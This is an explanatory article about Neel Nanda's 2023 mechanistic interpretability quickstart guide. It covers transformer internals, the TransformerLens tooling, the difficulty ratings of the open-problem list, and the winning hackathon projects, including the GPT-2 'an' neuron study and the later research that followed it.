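# Neel Nanda's Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide

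## What the guide is and what it assumes

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's weights and internal values to work out which algorithm it runs. Neel Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* is a short set of directions for people who want to try this kind of research in one weekend. Nanda wrote it in January 2023 for a hackathon run by Apart Research, which organises AI safety research weekends. He describes its spirit as a "speedrun" towards "maybe doing something useful", and hopes it will also help people with longer projects.

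At the time, Nanda had left Anthropic, where he had worked with Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, on reverse-engineering transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. When Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, in an episode released in early February 2023, Nanda was doing independent research and writing teaching material, and was about to join DeepMind's interpretability team.

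Nanda wrote the guide for a hackathon in the Alignment Jam (2023) series, which ran from Friday 20 January to the early hours of Monday 23 January. The guide's public date is later. Nanda's index page *Mechanistic Interpretability* lists it under 31 January 2023, as does *Interpretability (ML & AI)*, a list of posts on LessWrong, the discussion forum where he also shared it. Participants probably had an earlier copy. In the guide, Nanda recommends a "draft" tutorial by Stefan Heimersheim, and LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* list dates the finished tutorial to 24 January, so the wording most likely predates that day. Nanda's site also has a second copy, identical in wording, at an address labelled "old". None of this proves that participants had the text on the Friday evening. The event page pointed them to "starter resources" and to Nanda's list of research ideas, without naming the guide.

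### The documents around it

Most of the guide's lines point to longer pieces Nanda had written in the preceding month, so it makes little sense alone. It condenses Concrete Steps, his post of 25 December 2022; LessWrong estimates six minutes' reading for the guide and twelve for the original. Concrete Steps is a course of study, with prerequisites in order and a test for each. For instance, a newcomer should be able to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits before going further. Nanda thought a weekend was too short for such a course, so in the guide he reverses the order and advises readers to choose a problem first, start on it, and go back to the learning material whenever they get stuck.

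Readers can look things up in Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, posted on 21 December. He intended it both as a reference and as a map of the field that a newcomer could read from the top. The guide's readers need it only as a reference, though he suggests reading a section in full if it bears closely on the project. To choose a project, they can use Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence of posts that opens with Concrete Steps. The last post went up on 19 January, the day before the hackathon.

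### The case for starting here

Nanda cares about mechanistic interpretability because of AI alignment, the research that aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He writes that current models are "inscrutable black boxes". He would feel much happier about living alongside systems at or beyond human level if people could tell what the models were thinking and why they acted as they did. He calls this opinion "extremely biased".

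Nanda's practical argument is that getting started is easy. The field was young, so he expected plenty of easy problems to remain. Beginners could study a smallish model that was already trained, and they didn't need their own hardware because Google's Colab service runs Python notebooks in a browser and provides free graphics processors. They could also copy from demonstration notebooks. In Concrete Steps, Nanda adds that simple experiments on small models take minutes, while ordinary machine learning experiments can take hours or days. This is probably the strongest point in favour of a weekend format, because participants have time to try many ideas that turn out to be wrong. Nanda gives no evidence in the guide itself that easy problems remain, but readers could test the claim against the list of 200 problems.

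Nanda says the bar for entry is lower than elsewhere in alignment but "still far from zero", and that a weekend is too short to learn the prerequisites properly. He therefore tells readers that it is fine to spend the whole event learning, without finishing a project.

The guide doesn't address an objection that Filan raised in the interview. Research that explains how networks work may help companies build more capable ones faster than it helps anyone make them safe. Nanda called this a valid concern and his best guess at how his work could do net harm. He mentioned a paper on S4, a transformer rival whose design may have drawn on a mechanism that he and his Anthropic colleagues had described. He was less worried about studies of small models and particular circuits, which make up most of what the guide proposes.

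### One sentence through a small transformer

Nanda uses terms such as "unembed", "induction heads" and "superposition" in the guide without defining them. Most of the missing vocabulary can be explained by following the text "The Eiffel Tower is in" through a language model, which should predict " Paris" next. Nanda uses this example in the glossary to illustrate how a model could recall a fact, not to report measurements of a real model. The sizes below are those of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

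**Tokens.** The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of about 50,000. The example becomes five tokens: "The", " Eiffel", " Tower", " is" and " in", with the leading space as part of the token. Rare strings take more tokens than common ones. By Nanda's count, "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes five, and random typing of about the same length takes fifteen.

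**Residual stream.** A lookup table converts each token into a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. Each position has its own residual stream, so this example has five. GPT-2 Small then applies twelve blocks in turn, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Information can pass from one layer to a later one only through the residual stream, so Nanda compares it to shared memory.

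**Attention head.** Each attention layer contains twelve heads, which work in parallel. Heads are the only components that move information between positions, and in this kind of model they move it only forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones. A head makes two calculations. To settle where to take information from, it computes a query vector at the receiving position and a key vector at each position up to and including that one. The dot product of the query with key j gives a score s_j, and the head converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

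a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The head computes a value vector v_j at each source position to determine what information to move, then takes the weighted average Σ_j a_j v_j. A final matrix maps that average back to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream at the receiving position.

In the example, some early head must move the information " Eiffel" to the " Tower" position, since only attention heads can move information between positions. Suppose later layers then compute the landmark's location there. Another head's query at " in" might encode "final token of a proper noun". The key at " Tower" encodes the same property, so its attention score is far higher than the others. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to " Tower", and the value copied to " in" carries "located in Paris".

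The MLP layers work out the location. They process information at each position without moving it to others, and each layer has 3,072 neurons. An **MLP neuron** takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed curve that takes most negative values to nearly zero. It then multiplies its output vector by the resulting number and adds it to the residual stream. A neuron thus reads one direction and writes another. At " Tower", a group of neurons could respond to the combination of " Eiffel" and " Tower" and write the location.

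**Logits.** After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final residual stream at " in" into one score, or logit, for every token on the list. The exponential formula given above for attention turns these logits into probabilities, whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for " Paris" is 2 higher than the logit for " London", " Paris" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

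All this adding makes the model easier to study. The final residual stream is the sum of the starting vector, the outputs of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, and some constant terms. Because the unembedding is linear, a researcher can estimate how much a single neuron contributed to the " Paris" logit. However, a step called LayerNorm rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it and again before the unembedding. LayerNorm divides the vector by its standard deviation, which is not a linear operation, so contributions do not separate quite as cleanly as they would in a plain sum.

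### Features, circuits and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents internally, for example "this text is Python code". Nanda calls the idea fuzzy and prefers to teach it by examples. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, tries several definitions and finds fault with the obvious ones. Defining a feature as a property people can articulate excludes anything a network represents that people do not understand. If any function of the input counts, an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". The working assumption in most of this research is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, the values a network computes on a given input. A larger component along that direction means more of the feature is present.

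A *circuit* is the part of the network that computes later features from earlier ones. One well-studied circuit makes the model predict " Mary" rather than " John" to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and several of the guide's suggested projects build on it.

*Superposition* means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Some superposition is close to unavoidable in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It causes little interference when features are rare. Suppose two unrelated features each occur in 1% of inputs and share one direction, the first as positive values and the second as negative. The direction then represents one feature clearly in about 2% of inputs, and both are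 present in only 0.01%.

If a layer has more features than neurons, its neurons cannot each stand for one thing. Researchers do find *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to unrelated subjects such as dice and poets. But these neurons are weak evidence of superposition, because a layer with no more features than neurons could still spread each feature over several neurons, which would look just as confusing to a beginner inspecting one neuron at a time.

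### The comparison with compiled programs

In the guide, Nanda explains mechanistic interpretability by analogy with reverse engineering software. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into a binary file that a machine can run but people can hardly read, and a reverse engineer tries to recover the source from the binary. Similarly, he writes, the researcher starts from a network's parameters and tries to recover its algorithm. Olah had worked out the analogy in more detail in June 2022. In Olah's version, parameters correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, activations to the contents of memory, and neurons or feature directions to variables.

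The analogy suggests how people could understand a language model without testing it on every possible input. Such testing is impossible because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. Engineers can't test an operating system on every input either, but they can understand it through its code, which is a finite description of what it does on all inputs. A network's parameters are also such a description, so people might understand the network in the same way if they can learn to read them.

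The comparison is weaker at that "if", because a compiled program had an author and a source text, whereas a network's parameters come from an automatic training process and there may be no tidy source to recover. In a later talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) calls it the field's core hypothesis that models learn algorithms people can comprehend. The analogy in the quickstart guide depends on this hypothesis. Nanda's *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* presents advice from Itay Yona, an expert in software reverse engineering, who tries to think like the programmer who wrote the code. That method doesn't carry over to a network, because no programmer wrote the algorithms it learned.

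The units of meaning are also harder to find in a network than in software. Reverse engineers of software work without variable names too, as Olah points out, but most bytes in memory hold one kind of thing, whereas many neurons do not. In his notes on his call with Yona, Nanda similarly writes that software represents its inputs in standard, familiar ways, while finding the representation is a large share of the work in a network.

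Nanda was surprised to learn from Yona that professional software reverse engineers rarely try to recover a program's full source. They guess which part of the program matters for their question, look for a telltale pattern, and examine closely only what they must. In December 2022, Nanda already saw that much of what he wanted was to locate the parts of a network relevant to a single task, and he has since grown pessimistic about the more ambitious kind of reverse engineering. The guide's wording implies a larger goal, but a single task or neuron is about as much as a reader can study in a weekend.

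## Following the guide: learning, tools and choice of problem

Nanda's instructions for the weekend are short. The reader watches his one-hour video on what a transformer is, then skims the demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, his Python library for looking inside language models. The reader then copies that notebook into Colab and writes code there, skims the list of open problems, picks one that appeals and starts on it. The rest of the guide is mostly for reference.

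The one long piece of study is optional. Nanda recommends building GPT-2 from scratch, with a video of an hour and a half and an exercise notebook that he expects to take two to eight hours. The notebook includes tests that check each part learners write. He thinks the exercise "will help a lot" but doesn't ask weekend participants to finish it. The video and notebook could take nine and a half hours in total. That could be worthwhile for someone who plans to take a language model apart, but it would be a poor use of the weekend for a project that involves reading texts and guessing what a neuron responds to.

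Nanda's firmest advice is that readers should use Colab and avoid technical setup altogether unless they know what they are doing, because Colab already has the main software installed. They need only a little PyTorch, the framework underneath TransformerLens, and mainly the idea of a tensor, a grid of numbers with any number of axes.

### Why the problem comes before the theory

Nanda puts the problem first because it gives the learning a direction. In the introduction to the 200 problems, he argues that working on a concrete question also shows people which skills they lack. He writes that much of the skill in this field is practical intuition, which people build best by playing with models. Even ideas that they should learn from papers make more sense once they have some experience.

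Nanda thinks people can start research with basic skills, but that good research is hard and PhD programmes take years to teach it. He is arguing against two attitudes he often sees in newcomers. Some believe they must master a great deal before trying research. Others expect research to be easy, and conclude that they aren't cut out for it when they get stuck.

One weakness of this order is that beginners choose a problem before they can tell whether it is tractable. Nanda does much of the judging for them by rating problems for difficulty and shortlisting areas that suit a hackathon. A second weakness is harder to fix. People who look things up only when they are stuck won't do so when a mistake, such as a wrong explanation of a neuron, feels like progress.

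### Looking inside a model with TransformerLens

Most machine learning software is for training or using models. When Nanda left Anthropic and tried independent research, he found very little open software for examining a model's internals, so he wrote TransformerLens. Its interface borrows heavily from that of Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. A user loads a model and runs it on some text while the library stores the activations. The user can then look at the stored values and run the model again with one of them changed.

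In the library's current version, the first three steps on GPT-2 Small look like this, after a line that imports `TransformerBridge`:

```
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("The quick brown fox")
pattern = cache["blocks.4.attn.hook_pattern"]

pattern.shape     # 1, 12, 5, 5
pattern[0, 11]    # the 5-by-5 grid for one head
```

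The variable `cache` holds the stored activations under fixed names, and the third line fetches the attention weights from layer 4. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so layer 4 is the fifth of the model's twelve layers. The four numbers in the shape stand for one text, twelve heads, five receiving positions and five source positions. There are five positions because the library by default puts a start-of-text token before the text's four tokens.

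Each head therefore has a grid of 25 weights. The row for " fox" shows how the head's attention from that position is divided among the start token, "The", " quick", " brown" and " fox" itself. Every row adds up to 1, and the ten entries above the diagonal, which stand for later tokens, are zero. The twelve layers have 144 such grids, or 3,600 numbers, which someone could look through as pictures in a few minutes.

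The reader looks for grids with a recognisable shape. One of the 200 problems describes head 11 in layer 4 as a very sharp "previous token head", which attends from each token to the one before. In its grid, nearly all the weight should lie just below the diagonal, with " fox" attending to " brown" and " brown" to " quick". A beginner can check this in a minute or so, then test whether the pattern holds in other sentences.

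It is easy to read too much into such a grid. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of the field, that attention indicates where information may travel from, but doesn't establish what the information is or whether the prediction depends on it. To test whether the prediction depends on a head, the reader uses a hook, a small function that the library calls when the model reaches a chosen point in its computation. The function receives the activation at that point and can return a different one. Here it could set head 11's attention weights to zero and leave the other heads unchanged. The reader passes the hook to `run_with_hooks` and compares the logit for " jumps" with its value in the normal run. If the logit falls a lot, the head matters for this prediction.

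A head may matter even if deleting it hardly changes the logit, because GPT-2 Small has "backup" heads. Nanda notes that when researchers delete a certain important head in the indirect object task, a later head takes over its function. This makes deletion a worse test than one would naively expect. Hooks also allow activation patching, in which the researcher replaces an activation with its value from another run instead of with zero.

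The example also shows why Nanda recommends einops and einsum, two tools that let programmers label a tensor's axes when they rearrange or multiply it. The last two axes of the attention pattern both have length 5, so someone who confuses them gets no error message, and information seems to flow backwards in the resulting grid.

### The tools in 2026

A reader who follows the guide today will find a rather different TransformerLens library. Jonah Larson, its primary maintainer since February 2026, announced version 3 on 17 April in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026). Earlier versions had their own transformer implementation, and contributors had to fit each new kind of model into it. This let analysis code work on every supported model, but adding models was slow, and any difference from the original could cause bugs. Version 3 keeps the original implementation from Hugging Face, the main public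 repository of models, and wraps it in an adapter that gives the parts standard names. It launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families at the release of version 2.

Old notebooks should mostly still run, since the old loading command works throughout version 3, though Larson intends to remove it in the next major version. But a beginner who copies an analysis from 2023 and updates only the loading line may get different internal values without knowing why. Earlier versions adjusted a model's weights on loading, for example by merging LayerNorm's fixed scaling factors into the layer that follows, which preserves the model's predicted probabilities and makes it easier to divide a logit among components. The TransformerLens migration guide warns that the new loading command leaves the weights as they are unless the user also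 calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

The main alternative is NNsight, which has always worked on the original Hugging Face models. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes the trade-off between the two tools before version 3 of TransformerLens. TransformerLens gave every model the same interface, but its results differed slightly from the originals. NNsight reproduced the originals exactly, including all the inconsistencies between them. For example, GPT-2's layers are under `model.transformer.h`, while those of Meta's Llama models are under `model.model.layers`. When an update to Hugging Face's software changed the output format of Llama and Qwen layers, many interpretability experiments silently went wrong.

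Dumas wrote nnterp to get both advantages. It is a thin layer on top of NNsight that renames the parts of each model and runs checks when a model loads, such as whether attention weights add up to 1 and whether changing an activation changes the output. These checks caught the Hugging Face problem on the first day. Dumas doesn't present them as guarantees, and access to attention weights can still break when Hugging Face changes its code. In November 2025, nnterp also had no standard way to read MLP neurons, and many of the guide's projects require reading them.

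Version 3 of TransformerLens uses much the same design as nnterp, so the choice between uniformity and fidelity is far less stark than it was, though someone still has to write and test an adapter for each architecture. This matters little for a weekend project on GPT-2 Small, where TransformerLens is probably still the best choice because Nanda's demonstrations use it.

### How hard the problems are

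Nanda gives each of the 200 problems a difficulty rating, and calls the time estimates very rough guesses:

- **A:** a good beginner problem, taking a few days to two weeks after some preparation.
- **B:** approachable for beginners, but at least several weeks' work. Partial progress should come much sooner.
- **C:** harder or vaguer, and possibly a two- to three-month project for an intern.
- **D:** an ambitious, rough idea that needs a lot of planning before anyone can start.

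Many problems are rated as a range, such as B–C, because they have an easy version and a hard one. In the guide, Nanda tells hackathon participants that they should be able to get "traction" on anything rated A and perhaps on something rated B. He estimates that even an A problem takes most people longer than a weekend, and he assumes some preparation that a newcomer won't have done. So "traction" must mean a promising start, not a solution by the end of the weekend. The guide doesn't explain the scale, so participants could misread it.

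The list also contains more problems than the number in its title. A contributor called Kunvar turned it into a searchable database, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, with 339 entries in nine categories. Only 64 are rated A, and that count is slightly too high because the database reduces Nanda's rating ranges to single letters. The guide recommends six of the categories, leaving out training dynamics, image models and reinforcement learning. The last two contain no A problems.

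### Six areas for a weekend

Nanda says what knowledge is required for most of the areas. He is less explicit about results and failures, so several entries in those two columns of the table are inferred from his remarks. The counts come from Kunvar's database.

| Area | Entries (rated A) | Knowledge needed | Likely result by Sunday | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features | 63 (25) | Almost no coding, and no real understanding of transformers or TransformerLens | A tested guess about what a few neurons respond to | The guess fits the texts that activate a neuron most, but misses what it does elsewhere |
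| Algorithmic problems | 33 (9) | TransformerLens and transformer basics, without LayerNorm, tokenisation or the unembedding | The best chance of really understanding a small model | A clean answer that is of little use for understanding language models |
| Toy language models (one to four layers) | 23 (3) | Transformer basics; having built a transformer helps | Partial progress on one behaviour | Many plots and no conclusion |
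| Circuits in larger models | 38 (5) | As for toy models; for work on a known circuit, less detail but a good grasp of the original paper | A check of whether a known circuit also appears in another model | A shallow match, or a deletion test that backup heads spoil |
| Techniques and tooling | 59 (10) | Varies greatly with the project | One case where a standard method misleads, or a simple automatic detector | A project too big for the weekend, or a tool that nobody has tested on a known circuit |
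| Superposition | 45 (6) | Little about transformers, if the project uses tiny artificial models | A striking pattern in a tiny model | The pattern has nothing to do with real models |

For a project on learned features, the participant uses Neuroscope, Nanda's website showing the texts that most strongly activate each neuron. The participant looks for a pattern in these texts, makes a guess, and then types new sentences into an interactive page to see whether the neuron responds as predicted. This test is essential because the top texts can be misleading. Several problems in the database concern an "interpretability illusion", in which a neuron seems to have one clear meaning on Python code, or on web text, but turns out to have several when the researcher combines the two.

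Algorithmic problems look like the best choice for someone who can program. The participant invents a small task, such as sorting a list of numbers, trains a small model to do it, and works out how the model does it. Because the participant designed the task, they know the right answer for every input. Nanda thinks projects in this area are the most likely to reach a satisfying end, and he recorded himself training and partly interpreting such a model in real time. In the introduction to the 200 problems, though, he concedes that the results are less useful than results about language.

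Work on the toy language models, of which TransformerLens had twelve at the time, is closer to ordinary research, and Nanda warns participants not to expect to finish anything. For larger models, he suggests an easier way to start, which is to take a known circuit and look for it in other models. Participants can reuse much of the original code. One A-rated problem, for example, is to look for the indirect object circuit in a set of models from Stanford.

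Superposition is the area where the guide's low barrier to entry is most misleading. A participant can train a tiny network in minutes without knowing what an attention head is. But Nanda says that it is easy to find something "cool" there that isn't relevant to real models, and that a principled project takes a lot more skill. He still recommends the area as fun and educational, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn, but it is probably the worst of the six areas for someone who hopes to contribute to the field in two days.

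### What people did with the list

The best record of uptake is the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, which Jay Bailey made so that people could sort the problems by difficulty. He wrote in the announcement post, *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability*, that it should also help them find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. Volunteers leave their names and the date beside a problem, and a separate column lists completed work.

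About 18 of the first 98 problems, which cover three categories and the start of a fourth, have some finished or related work listed beside them. These include around 11 of the 33 algorithmic problems and 6 of the 38 on circuits in larger models, but none of the 23 on toy language models. This fits Nanda's view that algorithmic projects are the most likely to be finished.

The 18 entries range from a Colab notebook on finding the larger of two numbers to full research papers, and one contributor offers only "a partial solution", so the figure is not a count of solved problems. Some of the papers may not have been influenced by the list. The sheet also depends on people reporting their own work, so it surely misses some. Contributors may not have read the quickstart guide, since most people could have found the problems without it. However, at least one piece of work, on how GPT-2 continues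 number sequences, began at a hackathon.

In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the list, calling it "fairly out of date" and saying he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. He gave the example that it lacks sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that researchers train to break activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. New volunteers were still signing up in the spreadsheet in April and May 2025. In 2026 the front page of TransformerLens still recommended the list to newcomers, without repeating the warning.

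*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a later list that shares its title with Kunvar's database. Nanda is one of its 29 authors. The review covers methods and foundations, applications such as monitoring AI systems for unsafe reasoning, and social and policy questions. Neurons and attention heads are the natural units for a beginner because the software provides them ready-made, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally divide along those lines, since both often respond to several unrelated things. This argument counts against some of the guide's projects. The review is a much better account of what the field still needs to work out, but it has no beginner ratings, and few of its problems would fit into a weekend.

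## A weekend project from start to finish

Nanda wrote the guide for a hackathon that gave teams about 48 hours to complete a project. It ran online and at 11 sites at once, and teams entered 15 projects for $2,200 in prizes. Participants first rated one another's entries on five criteria from Alignment Jam: relevance to AI safety, value to mechanistic interpretability, novelty, generality (whether a result holds beyond one or two prompts) and reproducibility. Nanda, the final judge, then picked four winners.

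Joseph Miller and Clement Neo took first place with a project on how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The right article depends on the next word, but the model outputs one token at a time, so it has to choose the article before producing that word. They found a single MLP neuron in GPT-2 Large that strongly affects the choice. They relied on TransformerLens and Neuroscope, which is good evidence that Nanda's tools were usable in a weekend, though it doesn't show that Miller or Neo had read the guide.

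### Two prompts that differ in one word

Miller and Neo first had trouble finding a prompt that made " an" the model's top prediction. They gave up on GPT-2 Small and moved to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers instead of 12. The prompt that worked opens with a sentence about climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, then continues "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. Without the opening sentence, it ranked other continuations, such as " up", higher.

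They then replaced "apple" with "lemon", which made " a" the top prediction. The two prompts are otherwise identical, so any difference between the model's activations on them must come from that one word.

### From 36 layers to one neuron

Miller and Neo used the logit lens to find where the model settles on " an". This method applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model stopped there, to get a provisional prediction. They plotted the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". The difference moved towards " a" over the first 30 layers, then jumped towards " an" after the MLP in layer 31. They guessed that the early layers detect that an article is needed and favour " a" because it is more common.

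The logit lens shows when the prediction changes, but the researcher has to intervene to find out which parts cause the change. Miller and Neo did this with activation patching. They ran the model on the apple prompt (the "clean" run) and stored its activations. They ran it on the lemon prompt (the "corrupted" run). Then they ran the lemon prompt again with one activation replaced by its stored value from the apple run. If D is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a", the score for that activation is:

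recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

As an invented example, suppose D is 2.0 on the apple prompt and −1.0 on the lemon prompt, and patching one neuron raises the lemon value to 0.5. The recovery is 1.5 / 3.0, or 50%. A patch that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that pushes the model further towards " a" scores below zero.

They patched whole layers first. Among the attention layers, layer 26 seemed to move information about " apple" to the position of " picked". Among the MLP layers, 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 31 was the more interesting find, because the MLP in layer 0 matters for nearly everything GPT-2 does. Nanda's best guess is that the layer 0 MLP works as an extension of the embedding table.

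Next they patched the neurons of layer 31 one at a time. This works because neurons in the same layer don't feed into each other. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference, while patching the entire layer recovered 49%.

Patching one neuron can raise D more than patching its whole layer because some neurons' contributions are negative. In the invented example, neuron 892 raises D by 1.50. If some of the layer's other 5,119 neurons raise D by 0.60 in total and the rest lower it by 0.63, patching the whole layer raises D by 1.47, which is 49%. (Real effects don't add up this exactly, because later layers respond to the total.) So the other neurons may still affect D, as long as their effects nearly cancel out.

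Another puzzle is why patching layer 31 recovered only half the difference when the logit lens made that layer look responsible for all of it. Miller and Neo raised this while answering a reader's question, and weren't sure why. They suggested that a later layer might add to the logit for " a" on the lemon prompt, and that patching layer 31 would hardly change this.

The 50% is also easy to over-read. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, not whether the model needs them. A clean activation in layer 31 also reflects what the earlier layers computed from the clean prompt, so neuron 892 may only pass on their conclusion that "apple" starts with a vowel. Miller and Neo wrote that they still had no full answer to their question.

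### Does the neuron do this elsewhere?

One pair of prompts can't show what a neuron does in general, so they ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. They grouped the positions by neuron 892's activation and counted how often " an" was the top prediction in each group. The share rose somewhat noisily with activation until " an" was always the top prediction.

The same run showed why prompts had been so hard to find. The text contained " an" about 12,000 times, but the model made it the top prediction only 1,500 times. The model's probabilities may still have been right, because a model that correctly gave " an" a 30% chance in many places could rank another word first in all of them.

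Miller and Neo then took the dot product of the neuron's output weight vector with a token's embedding and called the result the neuron's *congruence* with that token. GPT-2 uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, so congruence is roughly how much the token's logit rises for each unit of the neuron's activation. Neuron 892 had a far higher congruence with " an" than with tokens like " any" or " had", and no other neuron in the model had nearly as high a congruence with " an".

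Miller and Neo also tested whether congruence could find such neurons without patching. Their first attempt, a neuron for " though", gave a messy plot because the neuron also promotes " however". They then required the token and the neuron to be each other's best match by a wide margin. Activation and prediction were strongly correlated for all of the top five pairs. That is encouraging, but five pairs from the top of a ranking are little evidence about the thousands below, and Miller and Neo said they didn't know whether congruence measures prediction in general.

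### The weekend version and its critics

Some of this work came after the hackathon. Neo posted the weekend entry under the username clementneo, as *We Discovered An Neuron*. Its abstract covers the prompts, the neuron-by-neuron patching and the claim that one neuron is largely responsible for " an". The longer write-up on LessWrong is dated 11 February 2023, three weeks later. In his review of the entry, Nanda suggested plotting the neuron's activation on other text and multiplying its output weights by the unembedding. The February version includes a much larger test on other text and the congruence measure, so both were most likely added after the weekend.

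Nanda was surprised that the project worked, because he hadn't seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to single neurons. He found the patching convincing and called the rest "weaker evidence and not very principled". He objected most strongly to a test in which the pair flipped the sign of the neuron's activation and called this ablation, which normally means setting it to zero. GPT-2's neurons almost never go noticeably below zero, so turning an activation of 10 into −10 puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and any damage may come from that. Nanda preferred to substitute the neuron's average activation, or its value on some unrelated text.

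A commenter on the write-up raised a different worry, that the pair might have tried many simple tasks and reported the one that gave a neat result. They replied that " a" against " an" was the first task they had looked at, and that they had checked the dataset and the weights because a single prompt proves little. These checks are the stronger part of the reply, because a lucky choice of task could explain a striking patching score but is unlikely to explain a consistent trend over 10 million tokens. The worry does apply to any claim that language models generally handle such choices with one neuron.

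Other readers questioned congruence because it ignores how strongly a neuron activates. A highly congruent neuron that barely activates may matter less than a moderately congruent one that activates strongly. Miller and Neo agreed that a score that also included the input weights might be better.

### What later work made of the neuron

Evidence against the wider claim appeared within months. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small completes a span of years with an end year later than the start. They patched the direct effect of each neuron in one important MLP layer. The most important neurons each promoted some years and demoted others, depending on the start year, but none computed "greater than" alone. The " an" neuron was thus a lucky first case for a beginner, because a single neuron usually doesn't explain a whole task.

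In their 2024 paper *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez investigated what activates such neurons, which they called "next-token neurons". They credited the hackathon result and earlier work by Geva and colleagues, who in 2022 had already identified neurons tied to particular tokens. They used congruence to find more next-token neurons, then looked for attention heads whose output matched each neuron's input weights. One head activated the " as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". They had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then use the description to predict its activity on new prompts. The average score in GPT-2 Large was about 0.575, where guessing would give 0.5, so the descriptions were informative but mostly weak. Removing a head lowered the token's probability only a little.

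*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), a larger study co-authored by Nanda, supports the use of output weights but suggests that one neuron per token is too simple a picture. It compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points. In all five medium-sized models, neurons that promote a coherent set of tokens become common after about the middle layer, with a sudden shift near the final layer towards neurons that suppress such sets. Several neurons often act on the same tokens, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as a way to average out errors.

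They also noticed that suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token is one they suppress. This matters for anyone using Neuroscope, because the top texts for a neuron that activates just before " an" could look alike whether it promotes the word or suppresses it. Miller and Neo's evidence from patching and weights shows which one neuron 892 does.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the best account so far of the original question, though for a different family of models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, they gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it should. Using auxiliary networks that break MLP layers into features, they found features for "accountant" that were active before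 the model produced the article. Setting these features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where the model had failed.

The effect was much weaker when they froze all the other features, so the planned noun seems to work largely through intermediate features that promote the article. Neuron 892 may play a similar intermediate role in GPT-2 Large, but this is a guess because the two models come from quite different families. Miller and Neo's prompt was also easier, because the noun was already in the text.

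Repeating their search on a recent model would take more care. Many newer models have neurons that multiply two input values, either of which can be positive or negative. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) still list Miller and Neo among the studies of individual neurons, and they describe a neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo whose output weights point towards "again". Its activations made sense as an "again" neuron only when both inputs were negative, which was about 17% of the time. A tool like Neuroscope would have missed these cases, because the neuron's highest activations came from another combination of signs, in which Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern.

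### The other three winners

Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer looked for the circuit that lets GPT-2 Small continue "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with " he". They used ACDC, a tool that automatically tests connections inside the model by removing them one at a time, then discards those that hardly affect the output. Their circuit kept 65% of the model's performance with 5% of its pairs of attention head and token position. Nanda thought the 5% figure made the circuit look more selective than it was, because most words in the sentence probably don't matter and their pairs drop out automatically. GPT-2 Small has 1,440 pairs on a ten-token prompt. If only five positions matter, half of those pairs are irrelevant, and the circuit uses 10% of the rest.

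Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) later used the weekend project as an example of new research with ACDC, the tool they present in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They describe three steps: early components process the name, two heads in layers 4 and 6 read it from there, and two late heads that attend to " is" pass the gender on to the output.

Michelle Lo, working alone, came third with *Automated Identification of Potential Feature Neurons*, which proposed a way to pick out neurons worth studying. Lo took the texts that activated a neuron most, measured how similar their words were in meaning, substituted related words to see whether the activation rose, and had GPT-3 describe what the words had in common. Nanda's main objection was that the descriptions were too broad. For example, one neuron responded to the "1" in "Page: 1" in a particular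 document format, a far narrower pattern than the one Lo described. The other participants had ranked the project fifth for mechanistic interpretability and twelfth for safety, based on only four ratings.

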